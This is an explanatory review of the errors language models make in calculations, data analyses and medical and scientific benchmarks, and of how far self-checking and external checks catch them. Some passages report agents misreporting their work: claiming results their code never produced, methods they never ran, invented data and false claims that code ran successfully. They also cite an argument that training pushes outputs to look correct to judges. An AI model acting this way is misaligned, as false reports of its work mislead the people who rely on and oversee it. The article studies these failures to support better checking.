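# Errors in technical and quantitative analysis by language models, and how far self-checking finds them

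## What an error is, and what it means to check one's own work

Language models are programs that generate text, and people now use them to write calculations, data analyses, research code, mathematical proofs and reports. Some of this output is wrong. Errors range from a misplaced decimal point to a study that rests on the wrong method, and many occur in work that reads well. People who rely on such work have reason to ask whether a model finds its own mistakes when told to look again, and what other kinds of checking add. "Error" and "checking" each cover several different things, so both terms need defining first.

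### How a model produces an analysis

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far. The software then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The model produces calculations the same way. When it writes "0.3 × 720 = 216", the digits are tokens that were likely at that point, and no calculator runs unless the model calls one.

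Recent models usually write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, describe sequences that often run to tens of thousands of tokens and that branch, backtrack and recheck earlier steps. Developers typically train this ability in two stages: first on questions paired with written-out reasoning, then by letting the model attempt problems and rewarding correct final answers. A reward that looks only at the final answer treats a lucky guess and a sound derivation alike, as Kim, Cho and Han point out in *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026). Flawed steps can therefore survive behind right answers. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, had a panel of models inspect attempts at competition mathematics by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super,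 and the panel flagged about one defect per attempt even where the final answer was correct. (Those flags are the panel's opinion. No human confirmed them.)

Models also use tools, through a surrounding program that lets them run code, open files and search, and feeds the results back into the text. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight such systems on 100 research tasks, and an attempt took 92 steps on average. Each attempt leaves behind code, logs and data files as well as a report. The report is still generated text, and it may not match the files. Fei and colleagues describe agents that claim a result their own code does not produce, or a method their logs show they never ran.

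Fluent wording reveals little about whether an analysis is correct, because a right calculation and a wrong one can differ by two swapped digits in otherwise identical prose. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* by Song, Han and Goodman (2026) reports that researchers trace some failures to next-token training, which favours completing familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) offers a plausible argument, though not a measurement, that later training on human feedback optimises work to appear correct to human judges, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

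A model's statement of confidence does not help much either, because it is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often it is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between the confidence models gave to correct and incorrect answers. Confidence depended more on whether an answer was presented as the model's own, which is a bad starting point for self-checking. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when the same answer was presented as the model's own.

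### One heating bill, six errors

An error type is a class of mistake defined by what went wrong. The main types can all occur when calculating the cost of running a 300-watt heater for 30 days at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is the energy a one-kilowatt device uses in an hour. The heater draws 0.3 kilowatts and 30 days is 720 hours, so it uses 0.3 × 720 = 216 kilowatt-hours, which costs $43.20.

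| Error type | What the answer contains | Cost stated | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread condition | 20 days instead of 30, so 144 kWh | $28.80 | Rereading the question |
| Unit error | 300 kilowatts instead of 300 watts, so 216,000 kWh | $43,200 | Rereading, or a rough idea of heating costs |
| Arithmetic slip | 0.3 × 720 = 261 | $52.20 | Redoing the multiplication |
| Wrong modelling assumption | Full power for all 720 hours, though a thermostat keeps the heater on only half the time | $43.20 (true cost $21.60) | Knowledge of the heater |
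| Fabrication | A price list, which does not exist, as the source of the $0.20 tariff | $43.20 | Searching for the price list |
| Unsupported step | "So the heater is the largest item on the electricity bill" | $43.20 | Rereading: nothing in the text concerns the other items |

In half of the rows, the stated cost is the textbook answer. A grader who compares final numbers with an answer key would pass all three, including the one that is off by a factor of two for the person paying the bill. What counts as an error therefore depends on the standard, which can itself be wrong. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) sorted by hand the answers a model was marked wrong for, and they needed a class for cases where the answer key was wrong or the model had been right.

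A careful reader who has both the question and the answer can see the misread condition, the slip, the unsupported conclusion and the unit error. Even a reader who skips the working can see that $43,200 is absurd for a month of heating. Most unit errors are harder to spot. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) planted errors in a dataset of material properties and tested a simple check against plausible bounds. Every value the check flagged was wrong, but it caught only 38% of the unit errors because the rest stayed within the plausible range.

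The thermostat and the price list are different because the evidence lies outside the text. A model may well have learned that heaters have thermostats, so on rereading it could consider that the heater might not run all the time, but it cannot establish that this heater runs half the time. The invented price list looks like any other citation when the model rereads it.

Fabrication includes not only invented sources but any number, result or check that the model presents as real and that does not exist. Expert reviewers in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) flagged invented data in the output of two data-analysis agents, and false claims that code had run successfully. But an unsupported number may be real and simply misplaced. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by research agents and traced their figures back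 to the agents' files. Of 53 unsupported numerical claims, 47 were real values that belonged to a different experiment, run or statistic. The other six had no match in the available files, which does not prove that the agent made them up. The labels are somewhat uncertain. When one annotator relabelled 20 claims blind, 75% of the labels stayed the same, and the changes were all toward misplaced numbers. The distinction matters to readers because checking that a number exists does not show whether it is misplaced.

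### Detection, location and correction

For the wrong answer of $52.20, detection is noticing that it is wrong, location is pointing to 0.3 × 720, and correction is producing $43.20. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, defined these as separate tasks and tested three older models on grade-school word problems. Of its own wrong solutions, GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 82% and, when asked to verify and correct its work, corrected 27%. Claude 3 Haiku detected 10% and corrected 29%. A model can correct more errors than it detects because, when asked to check, it often solves the problem again and sometimes gets it right.

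Locating an error seems to be the hardest of the three, though the evidence is messy. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to find the faulty step in a student's work even when they were given the solution. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compared where models placed an error with where stronger reference models placed it. In one of its two set-ups, the models placed the error too late in 58% of cases, so they kept the original mistake in the part they built on. In the heater example, this would mean identifying the final multiplication by $0.20 as the error and leaving 261 in place.

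*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), drawing on earlier work, holds that models do repair an error once someone tells them where it is. Li's abstract states the opposite, that hints about location hurt every model. Li's hints came from the models' own guesses, however, so poor guesses could explain the damage. The paper's results also do not bear out "every": DeepSeek's repairs rose with hints, from 5 of 30 to 8 of 30. (This is an unsupported step in the sense of the table above, in a paper about finding errors.)

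A check that correctly locates an error can still leave out information that helps to fix it. Wang and colleagues gave Nemotron 3 Super a second try at 877 flagged solutions. It got 71.2% right when given only the positions of the suspect steps, and 76.2% when given a description of what was wrong and how serious it was.

### Self-checks and outside checks

A self-check is a model's review of its own work with no new information from outside. A model does this when it is told to "check your answer" or when it rechecks its work during a long reasoning stage. An outside check is a test whose result does not depend on the model that did the work: running code, comparing results with those of an established program, running a proof through a proof checker, or asking another reviewer.

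Many real checks are only partly external. If the model multiplies 0.3 by 720 in Python, the product will be correct, but the model still chose the figure of 720 hours itself. If it then writes a test for its program with 216 kilowatt-hours as the expected value, the test will pass even though the calculation still ignores the thermostat. A second model counts as an outside check, but its agreement is limited evidence because it may read the question the same way and miss the same thing.

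The material a reviewer can see also affects how many errors it finds. Fei and colleagues compared two automatic reviewers with human experts on 50 research attempts. The first, a single call to Claude Opus 5, received only the transcript and found 63.5% of the failure patterns the experts had marked. The second could also open the code, logs and data files and run code, and it found 80.7%. It also used a detailed rubric that the first reviewer did not have, so access to the files may not explain the whole gain.

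### Catch rate and false alarm rate

The catch rate, called recall in technical papers, is the share of errors that a reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct work that the reviewer wrongly flags. A reviewer can get a perfect catch rate by marking everything as wrong, or avoid all false alarms by marking nothing, so each rate means little without the other. Li's detection figures have this weakness because Li showed the models only wrong solutions, so a model that answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 100%.

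The usefulness of a flag also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a reviewer with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% checks 1,000 heater calculations. If 200 are wrong, it flags 160 of those and 80 correct ones, so two flags in three point to real errors. If only 20 are wrong, the same reviewer flags 16 of those and 98 correct ones, so about one flag in seven points to a real error. As models improve and make fewer errors, a human reader has to check more false alarms for each error found, unless the false alarm rate also falls.

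Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, and it can be high even when the catch rate is low. In solutions to olympiad problems that humans had checked for errors step by step, Wang and colleagues found that 81.7% of the steps flagged by Claude Opus 4.6 (a February 2026 model) were wrong, but that the model missed more than a third of the wrong steps. They rank reviewers mainly by a score that combines the catch rate with the share of correct steps left unflagged, so a reviewer that flags every step scores zero.

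Real documents don't come with a list of their errors, so researchers who want to measure a catch rate often plant errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted them in research papers and acknowledges that its results do not show how often reviewers raise false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) prepared 15 clean and 45 altered copies of papers in each of two fields, astrophysics and machine learning, so a flag on a clean copy can be counted as a false alarm. This count is imperfect because a published paper may contain mistakes of its own. Both papers caution that planted errors may not resemble the ones authors make.

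### Why published lists of error types differ

The six types in the heater table are one way to classify errors. Researchers have published many other classifications, which differ mostly because they use different criteria.

One approach sorts errors by the stage of work at which they occur. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists five types in the order of a data analysis: mistaking the scope of the task, choosing the wrong variables, applying the wrong method, misjudging how variables relate, and drawing a conclusion the analysis does not support. Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, divide eight types among three stages: setting up a mathematical problem, reasoning through it, and stating the answer. *SMART* (2025) traces the approach to Newman's Error Analysis, a method teachers use to find where a pupil's solution to a word problem went wrong.

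Errors can also be sorted by cause. In *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, Yang and Li (2026) adapt a scheme for programming students and distinguish careless slips, gaps in knowledge, misconceptions, wrong choices of procedure, and "structural blindness", a failure to see how the parts of a problem interact. Their aim is tutoring, where the right remedy depends on the cause of the error.

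The working behind the $43,200 heating bill is enough to classify the error by stage, as a mistake in handling the variables and their units. It is not enough to classify the error by cause, because a slip and a misconception about what a kilowatt is could look the same on the page. A teacher can ask the pupil how the mistake happened. A model will also give an explanation if asked, but that explanation is weak evidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small study of six models guessing authors' ages, found that the model that gave an extensive and specific diagnosis of its own error was also the least accurate and the most confident.

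Labels by cause are therefore less stable. Yang and Li asked GPT-5 for wrong answers of a specified type, and an author who inspected 100 drafts judged that 18% were of another type. When GPT-5 was the judge, the figure was 8%. Fei and colleagues sort failures by both stage and root cause, into 45 patterns. Their three experts needed five rounds of revision to reach close agreement, and agreed more easily on contradictions between code and report than on failures of judgment.

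The counting rules differ too. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* labels only the first error in each answer, while Yoshida and colleagues use 21 error types and let one answer fall under several. An answer that assumes 20 days and also multiplies incorrectly counts as one error under the first rule and two under the second, so percentages from the two papers are not directly comparable even where their error types have the same names.

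## Mistakes in worked calculations, counted by type

Yoshida and colleagues took their 21 error types from a count of 583 wrong answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta released in December 2024. The problems came from MATH, a test of 5,000 problems from secondary school to early university level. The model reasoned in writing, in at most 1,024 tokens and without tools, and the researchers excluded problems on which it ran out of tokens before answering. A program compared the final answers with the answer key. The researchers then removed cases where the model had written the right answer in another form, such as 1 − √2 for −√2 + 1.

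They sorted the errors by hand because earlier studies had found that models classify errors unreliably. Starting from broad categories in previous work, they read the working behind each wrong answer and grouped similar mistakes together. The table gives their counts. The egg example is a real case from the paper. The other examples are made up, based on two of the paper's sample problems. The first problem is to find the radius of the circle 9x² − 18x + 9y² + 36y + 44 = 0, which is 1/3. The second is to find the return speed of a car that drives 120 miles out at 60 miles per hour and averages 45 miles per hour for the round trip. The answer is 36 miles per hour.

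| Class | Errors | Most common kinds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 185 | Misreading a figure, table or graph (69); ignoring a stated condition (53) | A collection of at least 200 eggs leaves one over when packed in twelves or in thirteens. Asked for the smallest possible number, the model answers 157 instead of 313 |
| Mathematical concepts | 32 | Misremembering a theorem or formula (19) | Taking 1/9, the square of the circle's radius, for the radius |
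| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 | Wrong numerical calculation (61); wrong algebraic step (39); miscounting (31) | Working out the total driving time, 240 ÷ 45, as 5.5 hours, so that the car returns at 34.3 mph |
| Logic | 230 | Applying a theorem that does not fit (77); drawing a conclusion that does not follow (57) | Treating 45 as the midpoint of the two speeds, so that the car returns at 30 mph |
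| Other | 52 | Copying the result wrongly into the final answer (37); no real error (15) | Deriving 36 mph and reporting 63 |

These are 634 labels on 583 answers, so at most 51 answers can have more than one.

Llama 3.3 misread 69 figures. It takes only text, and MATH supplies its figures as drawing code, so the model had to work out each shape from a list of coordinates and commands. This may be one reason it did so badly on geometry. The 583 wrong answers include 26% of the test's geometry problems but only 3% of its algebra problems.

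Yoshida and colleagues conclude from the low count of concept errors that the model's weakness is reasoning rather than mathematical knowledge. That conclusion depends on how they classified the 77 misapplied theorems. Another reader could call these gaps in knowledge, which would raise the concept errors from 32 to 109. The paper doesn't report how often two readers would choose the same class, and other evidence suggests that agreement could be low. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared raters who looked for one kind of reasoning failure in answers in eleven languages. It measured agreement by kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was at least 0.85 on whether an answer was correct, but at most 0.35 on whether a failure belonged to the category. Much of the disagreement seems to have come from the instructions. Two people given the same written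 instructions reached 0.66, and the model that did the original labelling reached 0.64 with one of them when given those instructions.

It is also unclear how far the count applies to other models. Yoshida and colleagues wrote a prompt with five specific questions, such as whether the model had picked up every condition in the text. With this prompt, Llama changed its answer from 157 eggs to 313, while a general instruction to pay attention had not changed it. Across the 4,300 problems they kept for testing, the prompt cut wrong answers by 3% for Llama, 2% for Google's Gemma 2 and 36% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They take this as a sign that models of similar size make the same errors. But they did not classify the other two models' errors, so it is unclear which of those errors the prompt prevented.

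### Why arithmetic goes wrong, and what code fixes

A person who multiplies 347 by 286 on paper works from right to left, carrying digits, but a model that writes the product directly starts at the left. The answer is 99,242, just short of 100,000, so even the first digit depends on carries that the model has not written down. Writing out the intermediate products helps, though the model can get any of their digits wrong too.

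Models do worse on powers and logarithms of decimal numbers, because no short written method exists and they have to approximate. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found that models working through medical formulas often made small errors in these operations that put the answer outside a 5% tolerance.

Running code removes these slips but, as in the heater example, the model still chooses the formula and the inputs. A program that searches for the smallest number above 1 that leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 12 and by 13 will return 157 every time, unless the model remembers to tell it about the 200 eggs. A program that solves (60 + x) / 2 = 45 will return exactly 30 for the car. In the count by Yoshida and colleagues, arithmetic and algebra make up about a fifth of the labels, so perfect execution would have left roughly four-fifths of the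 errors in place. (Code might also prevent some of the copying mistakes.)

### Medical calculations

Doctors use standard formulas and point scores to estimate kidney function, convert between opioids or judge the risk of a blood clot, and a wrong result can lead to a wrong dose. MedCalc-Bench, a test from 2024, covers 55 of these formulas and scores. The model reads a patient's notes, finds the relevant values, recalls the formula and calculates the result. The original scoring checks only the final answer, and for formulas it accepts results within 5% of the correct value.

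In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) graded the formula, extracted values, arithmetic and final answer separately, and required all four to be right. The score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. They also tightened the tolerance, to 0.005 for an answer with two decimals, so part of the fall may reflect rounding rather than hidden mistakes. A language model did the grading, and in a check on 46 questions it agreed with experts more often than the human annotators agreed with one another, except on extracted values.

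Many of the reported errors would be easy to miss. Several involve creatinine, a waste product in the blood that doctors use to assess the kidneys. A model may use yesterday's creatinine instead of today's, or a formula that does not suit a patient with acute kidney injury. It may also leave out the factor of 0.85 that one common formula requires for women, and so overstate their kidney function by 18%. A unit error can be much larger. Laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre or milligrams per decilitre, and 134 in the first unit is about 1.5 in the second. A model that enters 134 as milligrams per decilitre overstates creatinine by a factor of 88.

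Unit errors are hard to count separately because the categories overlap. Wang, Xia and colleagues use this same creatinine mistake to illustrate two of their error types, wrong extraction and wrong unit conversion. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) puts unit conversion under "other errors", together with formatting and dates.

Wang, Xia and colleagues also built a system that looks up the formula and has the model write code for the calculation. On questions with a formula, GPT-4o rose from 44% to 64%, and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-mini rose from 2% to 68%. On point scores, GPT-4o rose only from 43% to 51%, but it reached 62% when shown a single worked example instead. Point scores involve little arithmetic and are hard because they require clinical judgment, such as deciding whether "trace ascites" in the notes (a little fluid in the abdomen) counts as ascites.

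*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reports that, after a switch to code, 80 of the remaining errors came from values the model had extracted wrongly and 66 from the code it had written. The extraction errors were concentrated in scores that require clinical judgment, such as the HEART score for chest pain. In one faulty program, a wrong rule for converting between steroids produced a dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.029 mg.

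Krohn-Grimberghe tested how much of the difficulty comes from remembering formulas. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 52% with the standard prompt and 81.5% when the prompt included the formula. With a slightly longer prompt, it got 198 of 1,100 questions wrong. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model with search and tools, solved 140 of those. Krohn-Grimberghe assumed, without testing, that it would also solve every question GLM-4.6V had solved. It would then score about 95%, or 97% after allowing for faulty and ambiguous questions. On this estimate, remembering the formula accounts for about 30 percentage points of the difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and extracting values for 3 to 5. The last two figures are rough because the stronger model may have been better at both extraction and arithmetic. Krohn-Grimberghe noticed only at the end that the prompt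 contained no guidance on converting units.

Some of the mistakes were in the answer key. Wang, Xia and colleagues removed 108 of the test's 1,048 cases as faulty or outdated. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the programs behind the key:

- The program for kidney function used a constant of 0.7 for men where the formula has 0.9. By the published formula, this makes the result about 26% too low for any man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre.
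- The opioid converter understated the strength of fentanyl patches by a factor of about 18.
- Because of a misspelled variable name, "liver_diease", patients with liver disease got no points for it.

A model that calculated these cases correctly would have lost marks for it.

Other tests have the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered 3,076 medical questions, and all twelve missed 107 of them. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65. This is only one model's judgment, and Claude may make the same mistakes as the other models. Still, once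 models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, many of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the test itself.

### Units and figures in astronomy

Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, gave models 300 questions from the US astronomy olympiad. GPT-5.5, without extra reasoning effort, scored 0.67 out of 1, with half credit for partly correct answers. In a sample of the models' answers, the researchers repeatedly found derivations that stopped halfway, mistakes in units or numerical scale, misread figures, and answers that ignored results from an earlier part of the same problem. They did not estimate how common each type of failure was.

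A unit mistake can leave the conclusion unchanged. One of the questions asks whether water that leaves Saturn's moon Enceladus at 400 metres per second escapes the moon's gravity. The escape speed is √(2gR), where the surface gravity g is 0.11 m/s² and the radius R is 250 km. With the radius in metres, this gives 235 metres per second, so the water escapes. A model that did not convert the radius from kilometres would get 7.4 metres per second and reach the same conclusion, so a grader would have to read the working to notice the mistake.

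GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 on the text-only questions and 0.59 on those with images. Lama and colleagues caution that the image questions may also be harder in other ways.

### Easy questions, answered sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows this weakness more clearly, using 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the error rates are probably higher than for easy questions in general.

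*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores for 18 models that had no access to code or search. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single try, so the leading models did no worse than people overall. A stricter score counts a family of four question variants only if the model answers each variant correctly on all four tries, which makes 16 correct answers. On that score, the same five models averaged 85.8%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% on a single try to 92.4% on the stricter score, and the weakest of the 18 got 18.6% of families fully right.

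The stricter score is more informative for someone relying on one answer. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread evenly over all questions, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, so the mistakes must cluster on certain questions. The average error rate is about 2%, but the risk is close to zero for most questions and much higher for some. A user usually can't tell from a single answer which kind of question it was. Asking again in a new conversation, or with different wording, can expose an unreliable answer because the replies may differ. Matching replies are weaker evidence that an answer is reliable, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

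Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that small error rates add up over a long piece of work. If each step has a 97% chance of being right, a calculation with 23 steps comes out right slightly less than half the time. This figure is only illustrative, because it assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them along the way.

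Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. Perception's share of the errors is clearly higher than the share of questions that include an image (58%). Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in the models it tested.

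To find a value that the model misread from a chart or scanned table, the reader has to compare the numbers the model took from the image with the image, which is only possible if the model lists them. Redoing the arithmetic will not reveal the error.

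## Choosing the wrong analysis for a dataset

An analysis with the right values and correct arithmetic can still mislead if it compares the wrong groups or answers a different question from the one asked. The usual example is a set of kidney stone records from the 1980s.

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared several ways of removing kidney stones. One group of 350 patients had open surgery, and another 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation. Treatment counted as a success if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, give the results by stone size:

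| Stones | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 2 cm) | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large (2 cm or more) | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Open surgery succeeded more often for small stones and for large ones, yet less often overall. The reason is that three-quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, which are harder to clear, while most of the keyhole patients had small ones. A fairer comparison applies each operation's two success rates to the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones:

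- Open surgery: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%
- Keyhole operation: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%

A program that divides 273 by 350 and 289 by 350 runs without error and correctly returns 78.0% and 82.6%. But the difference mostly reflects which patients got which operation, so the higher percentage for the keyhole operation is not a sound reason to recommend it.

Splitting the data isn't always right either. If the rows of the table stood for low and high blood loss during the operation, splitting by row could hide part of the operation's effect, because the operation itself affects blood loss. The numbers would be the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know that the stones had their size before anyone chose an operation.

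### Six kinds of question

Leek and Peng (2015) argue in *What is the question?* that the most common failure in data analysis is misidentifying the type of question being asked. They distinguish six types, and the kidney stone data can illustrate all of them.

| Type | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What do these data contain? | Which group of patients had the higher success rate? |
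| Exploratory | Which patterns are worth testing? | Does anything recorded about the patients go along with success? |
| Inferential | Would a pattern hold beyond these data? | Would the gap between the groups appear among other patients? |
| Predictive | What is the unknown value for a single case? | How likely is success for the next patient? |
| Causal | What would change, on average, if someone intervened? | Would more patients be free of stones if surgeons switched operations? |
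| Mechanistic | What process produces the outcome? | How do fragments stay behind after an operation? |

The keyhole operation's 82.6% success rate correctly answers the descriptive question. It is also a reasonable prediction for a patient when all we know is that the doctors chose that operation, but it is a misleading answer to the causal question. The inferential question needs another calculation. The adjusted gap between the operations is 5.4 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −1 to 12, so these data do not establish that open surgery is better either.

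### How SDABench computes its answers

*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* turns the six types into a test called SDABench, published in July 2026. The test covers biology, chemistry, environmental science, geography and physics, with 527 questions about real datasets and 6,000 about synthetic ones.

To make the synthetic data, the researchers had GPT-4o propose scientific scenarios, such as plants under stress, with variables, plausible ranges and equations that link them. A program used the equations to generate 50 datasets, adding measurement noise and irrelevant columns. Because the researchers have the equations, they know what causes what, which is seldom known for real data. Each dataset also supports all six types of question, so a low score on causal questions can't be due to harder datasets.

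Each question is a template with its blanks filled in, for example with the names of two variables to be tested for a significant correlation. Language models drafted the templates from questions in earlier tests. Each template has a program that computes the answer from the data and the values in the blanks. The researchers reviewed all 307 templates and their programs by hand, along with 2,000 sample questions. Every question also has a multiple-choice version, whose wrong options come from changes such as swapping two variables or altering a step of the calculation.

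The models wrote out their reasoning and a final answer. The paper describes no tool for running code, so in some wrong answers the model may have chosen a sound method but made an arithmetic error.

### Scores by type of question

SDABench tests 15 models, of which 13 are existing models and two are retrained versions of Llama 3.1. The strongest models are from early 2026. The table shows the percentage of open-ended questions about synthetic data that each of four of these models answered correctly. There were 400 questions of each type. Kimi K2.5 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

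| Type | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 94.75 | 94.50 | 93.00 | 84.50 |
| Inferential | 67.25 | 65.50 | 64.50 | 43.50 |
| Exploratory | 53.75 | 48.25 | 50.25 | 29.50 |
| Causal | 52.75 | 43.50 | 46.00 | 39.75 |
| Mechanistic | 47.00 | 35.75 | 45.00 | 70.00 |
| Predictive | 34.50 | 53.75 | 36.00 | 34.50 |

All four models do best on descriptive questions, but the order of the other types varies. Predictive questions are GPT-5.4's worst type and Gemini's third best. Kimi leads on mechanistic questions by 23 points. With four options to choose from, GPT-5.4 rose from 47% to 83% on mechanistic questions, presumably because recognising a mechanism is easier than constructing one, but fell from 53% to 41% on causal questions. The paper suggests that options can lead models to match surface patterns, but it doesn't test this.

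Results from retrained models make it less clear what the scores measure. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answered 5% of the open-ended questions correctly. After training on 3,600 synthetic questions set aside for that purpose, it reached 53%, and a version whose training also used the error types reached 55%, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model probably learned which procedure the answer key expects for each kind of template, rather than becoming good at scientific analysis in general. If so, some of the stronger models' errors may also be mismatches with the key's conventions rather than bad analysis.

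### Where the analyses go wrong

The researchers arrived at their five stages of error by reading through wrong answers. In the kidney stone data, an error at each stage could look like this:

- **Scope:** asked which operation works better, the model reports how many patients had each one.
- **Variable:** it compares the length of the hospital stay instead of the removal of stones.
- **Function** (the method): it averages 93.1% and 73.0% without weighting them by the number of patients, and so gives the overall success rate of open surgery as 83% instead of 78%.
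- **Relationship:** it treats stone size as irrelevant to success.
- **Conclusion:** it finds a gap of 5.4 points with an interval that includes zero, and declares open surgery proven better.

Weak models often failed early in the analysis. The two original Llama models chose the wrong variables in more than 30% of the cases where that error was possible. Stronger models made fewer such errors, and most of their failures came later. GPT-5.4 and the two DeepSeek models mainly made method errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made fewer of these but more often misjudged how variables relate. Among question types, method errors were most common in predictive questions (37.7%), and relationship errors in mechanistic ones (32.1%).

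The researchers labelled only the first error in each answer, which may exaggerate the shift to later stages. Suppose a weak model picks the wrong variables in 30 of 100 answers and the wrong method in half of the other 70, for a count of 35 method errors. A better model that always picks the right variables and picks the wrong method only 40% of the time would have a count of 40, even though it chooses methods better. The researchers divide each count by the number of cases in which the error could occur. This would correct for the problem if they exclude answers that already contain an earlier error, but their definition does not make clear whether they do.

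The labels are debatable. The central mistake in the kidney stone example, ignoring stone size, could be labelled as leaving out a variable, using a method that makes no adjustment, or missing a relationship. The paper doesn't state whether people or a model assigned the labels, or how often two labellers agreed. The exact shares are therefore less trustworthy, but the finding that late errors persist is still plausible because the best models got about half of the causal questions wrong.

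### Code that runs

A program can run the wrong analysis and still print a number, without the warning that a crash would give the user. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVerify*, measured how often this happens. They gave seven models 100 synthetic datasets and asked for code to estimate the effect of an event or policy. A reference program estimated the same effect from the same data.

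Of the 426 model-written programs that ran, 66 (15.5%) failed the comparison. Forty gave an estimate more than 50% away from the reference, and 26 gave no usable estimate. The 50% margin is generous, and a 10% margin raises the failure share to 27.2%. The share also depends on other scoring choices. Zhang and colleagues revised their scoring after collecting most of the answers, and the share was 56.1% and 33.1% under earlier versions. The models ranked the same under the first and last versions.

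The models' own descriptions of their results were little help in finding the failures. In a simple keyword check, the descriptions gave the right direction for the effect in 68% of the correct analyses and 60% of the incorrect ones. In an earlier trial, models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075, where the reference was 1.428. Both had applied a standard statistical routine to a truncated range of the data, and the code ran normally.

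A second experiment separated the choice of analysis from the programming. Nine models read descriptions of 23 published studies and chose a design, specifying which effect to estimate, whom to compare with whom, and what to hold fixed. They then wrote code for synthetic data with the same structure. Both the estimate and its standard error matched the reference in 15.0% of cases. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's design with their own and added instructions on details such as units, the share rose to 51.5%.

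Most of the remaining failures seem to have been programs that didn't run, some because the model hit a length limit. In attempts where the code ran under both designs, the match rate rose from 35.9% to 98.5%. These were probably the easier cases, but nearly all the mismatches among them came from the design and its conventions.

### Newer models with code tools

Later tests let newer models run code and revise it, which answers one objection to SDABench. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted patterns in public tables on subjects such as house prices and bicycle rentals, then asked six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find them. The models could run Python. They correctly answered 83.8% of questions about faults in the data, such as which column marks the corrupted rows. They scored 41.9% on questions about how variables affect the outcome,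 such as which one has an effect that rises to a peak and then falls. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on these questions, with 71.9%.

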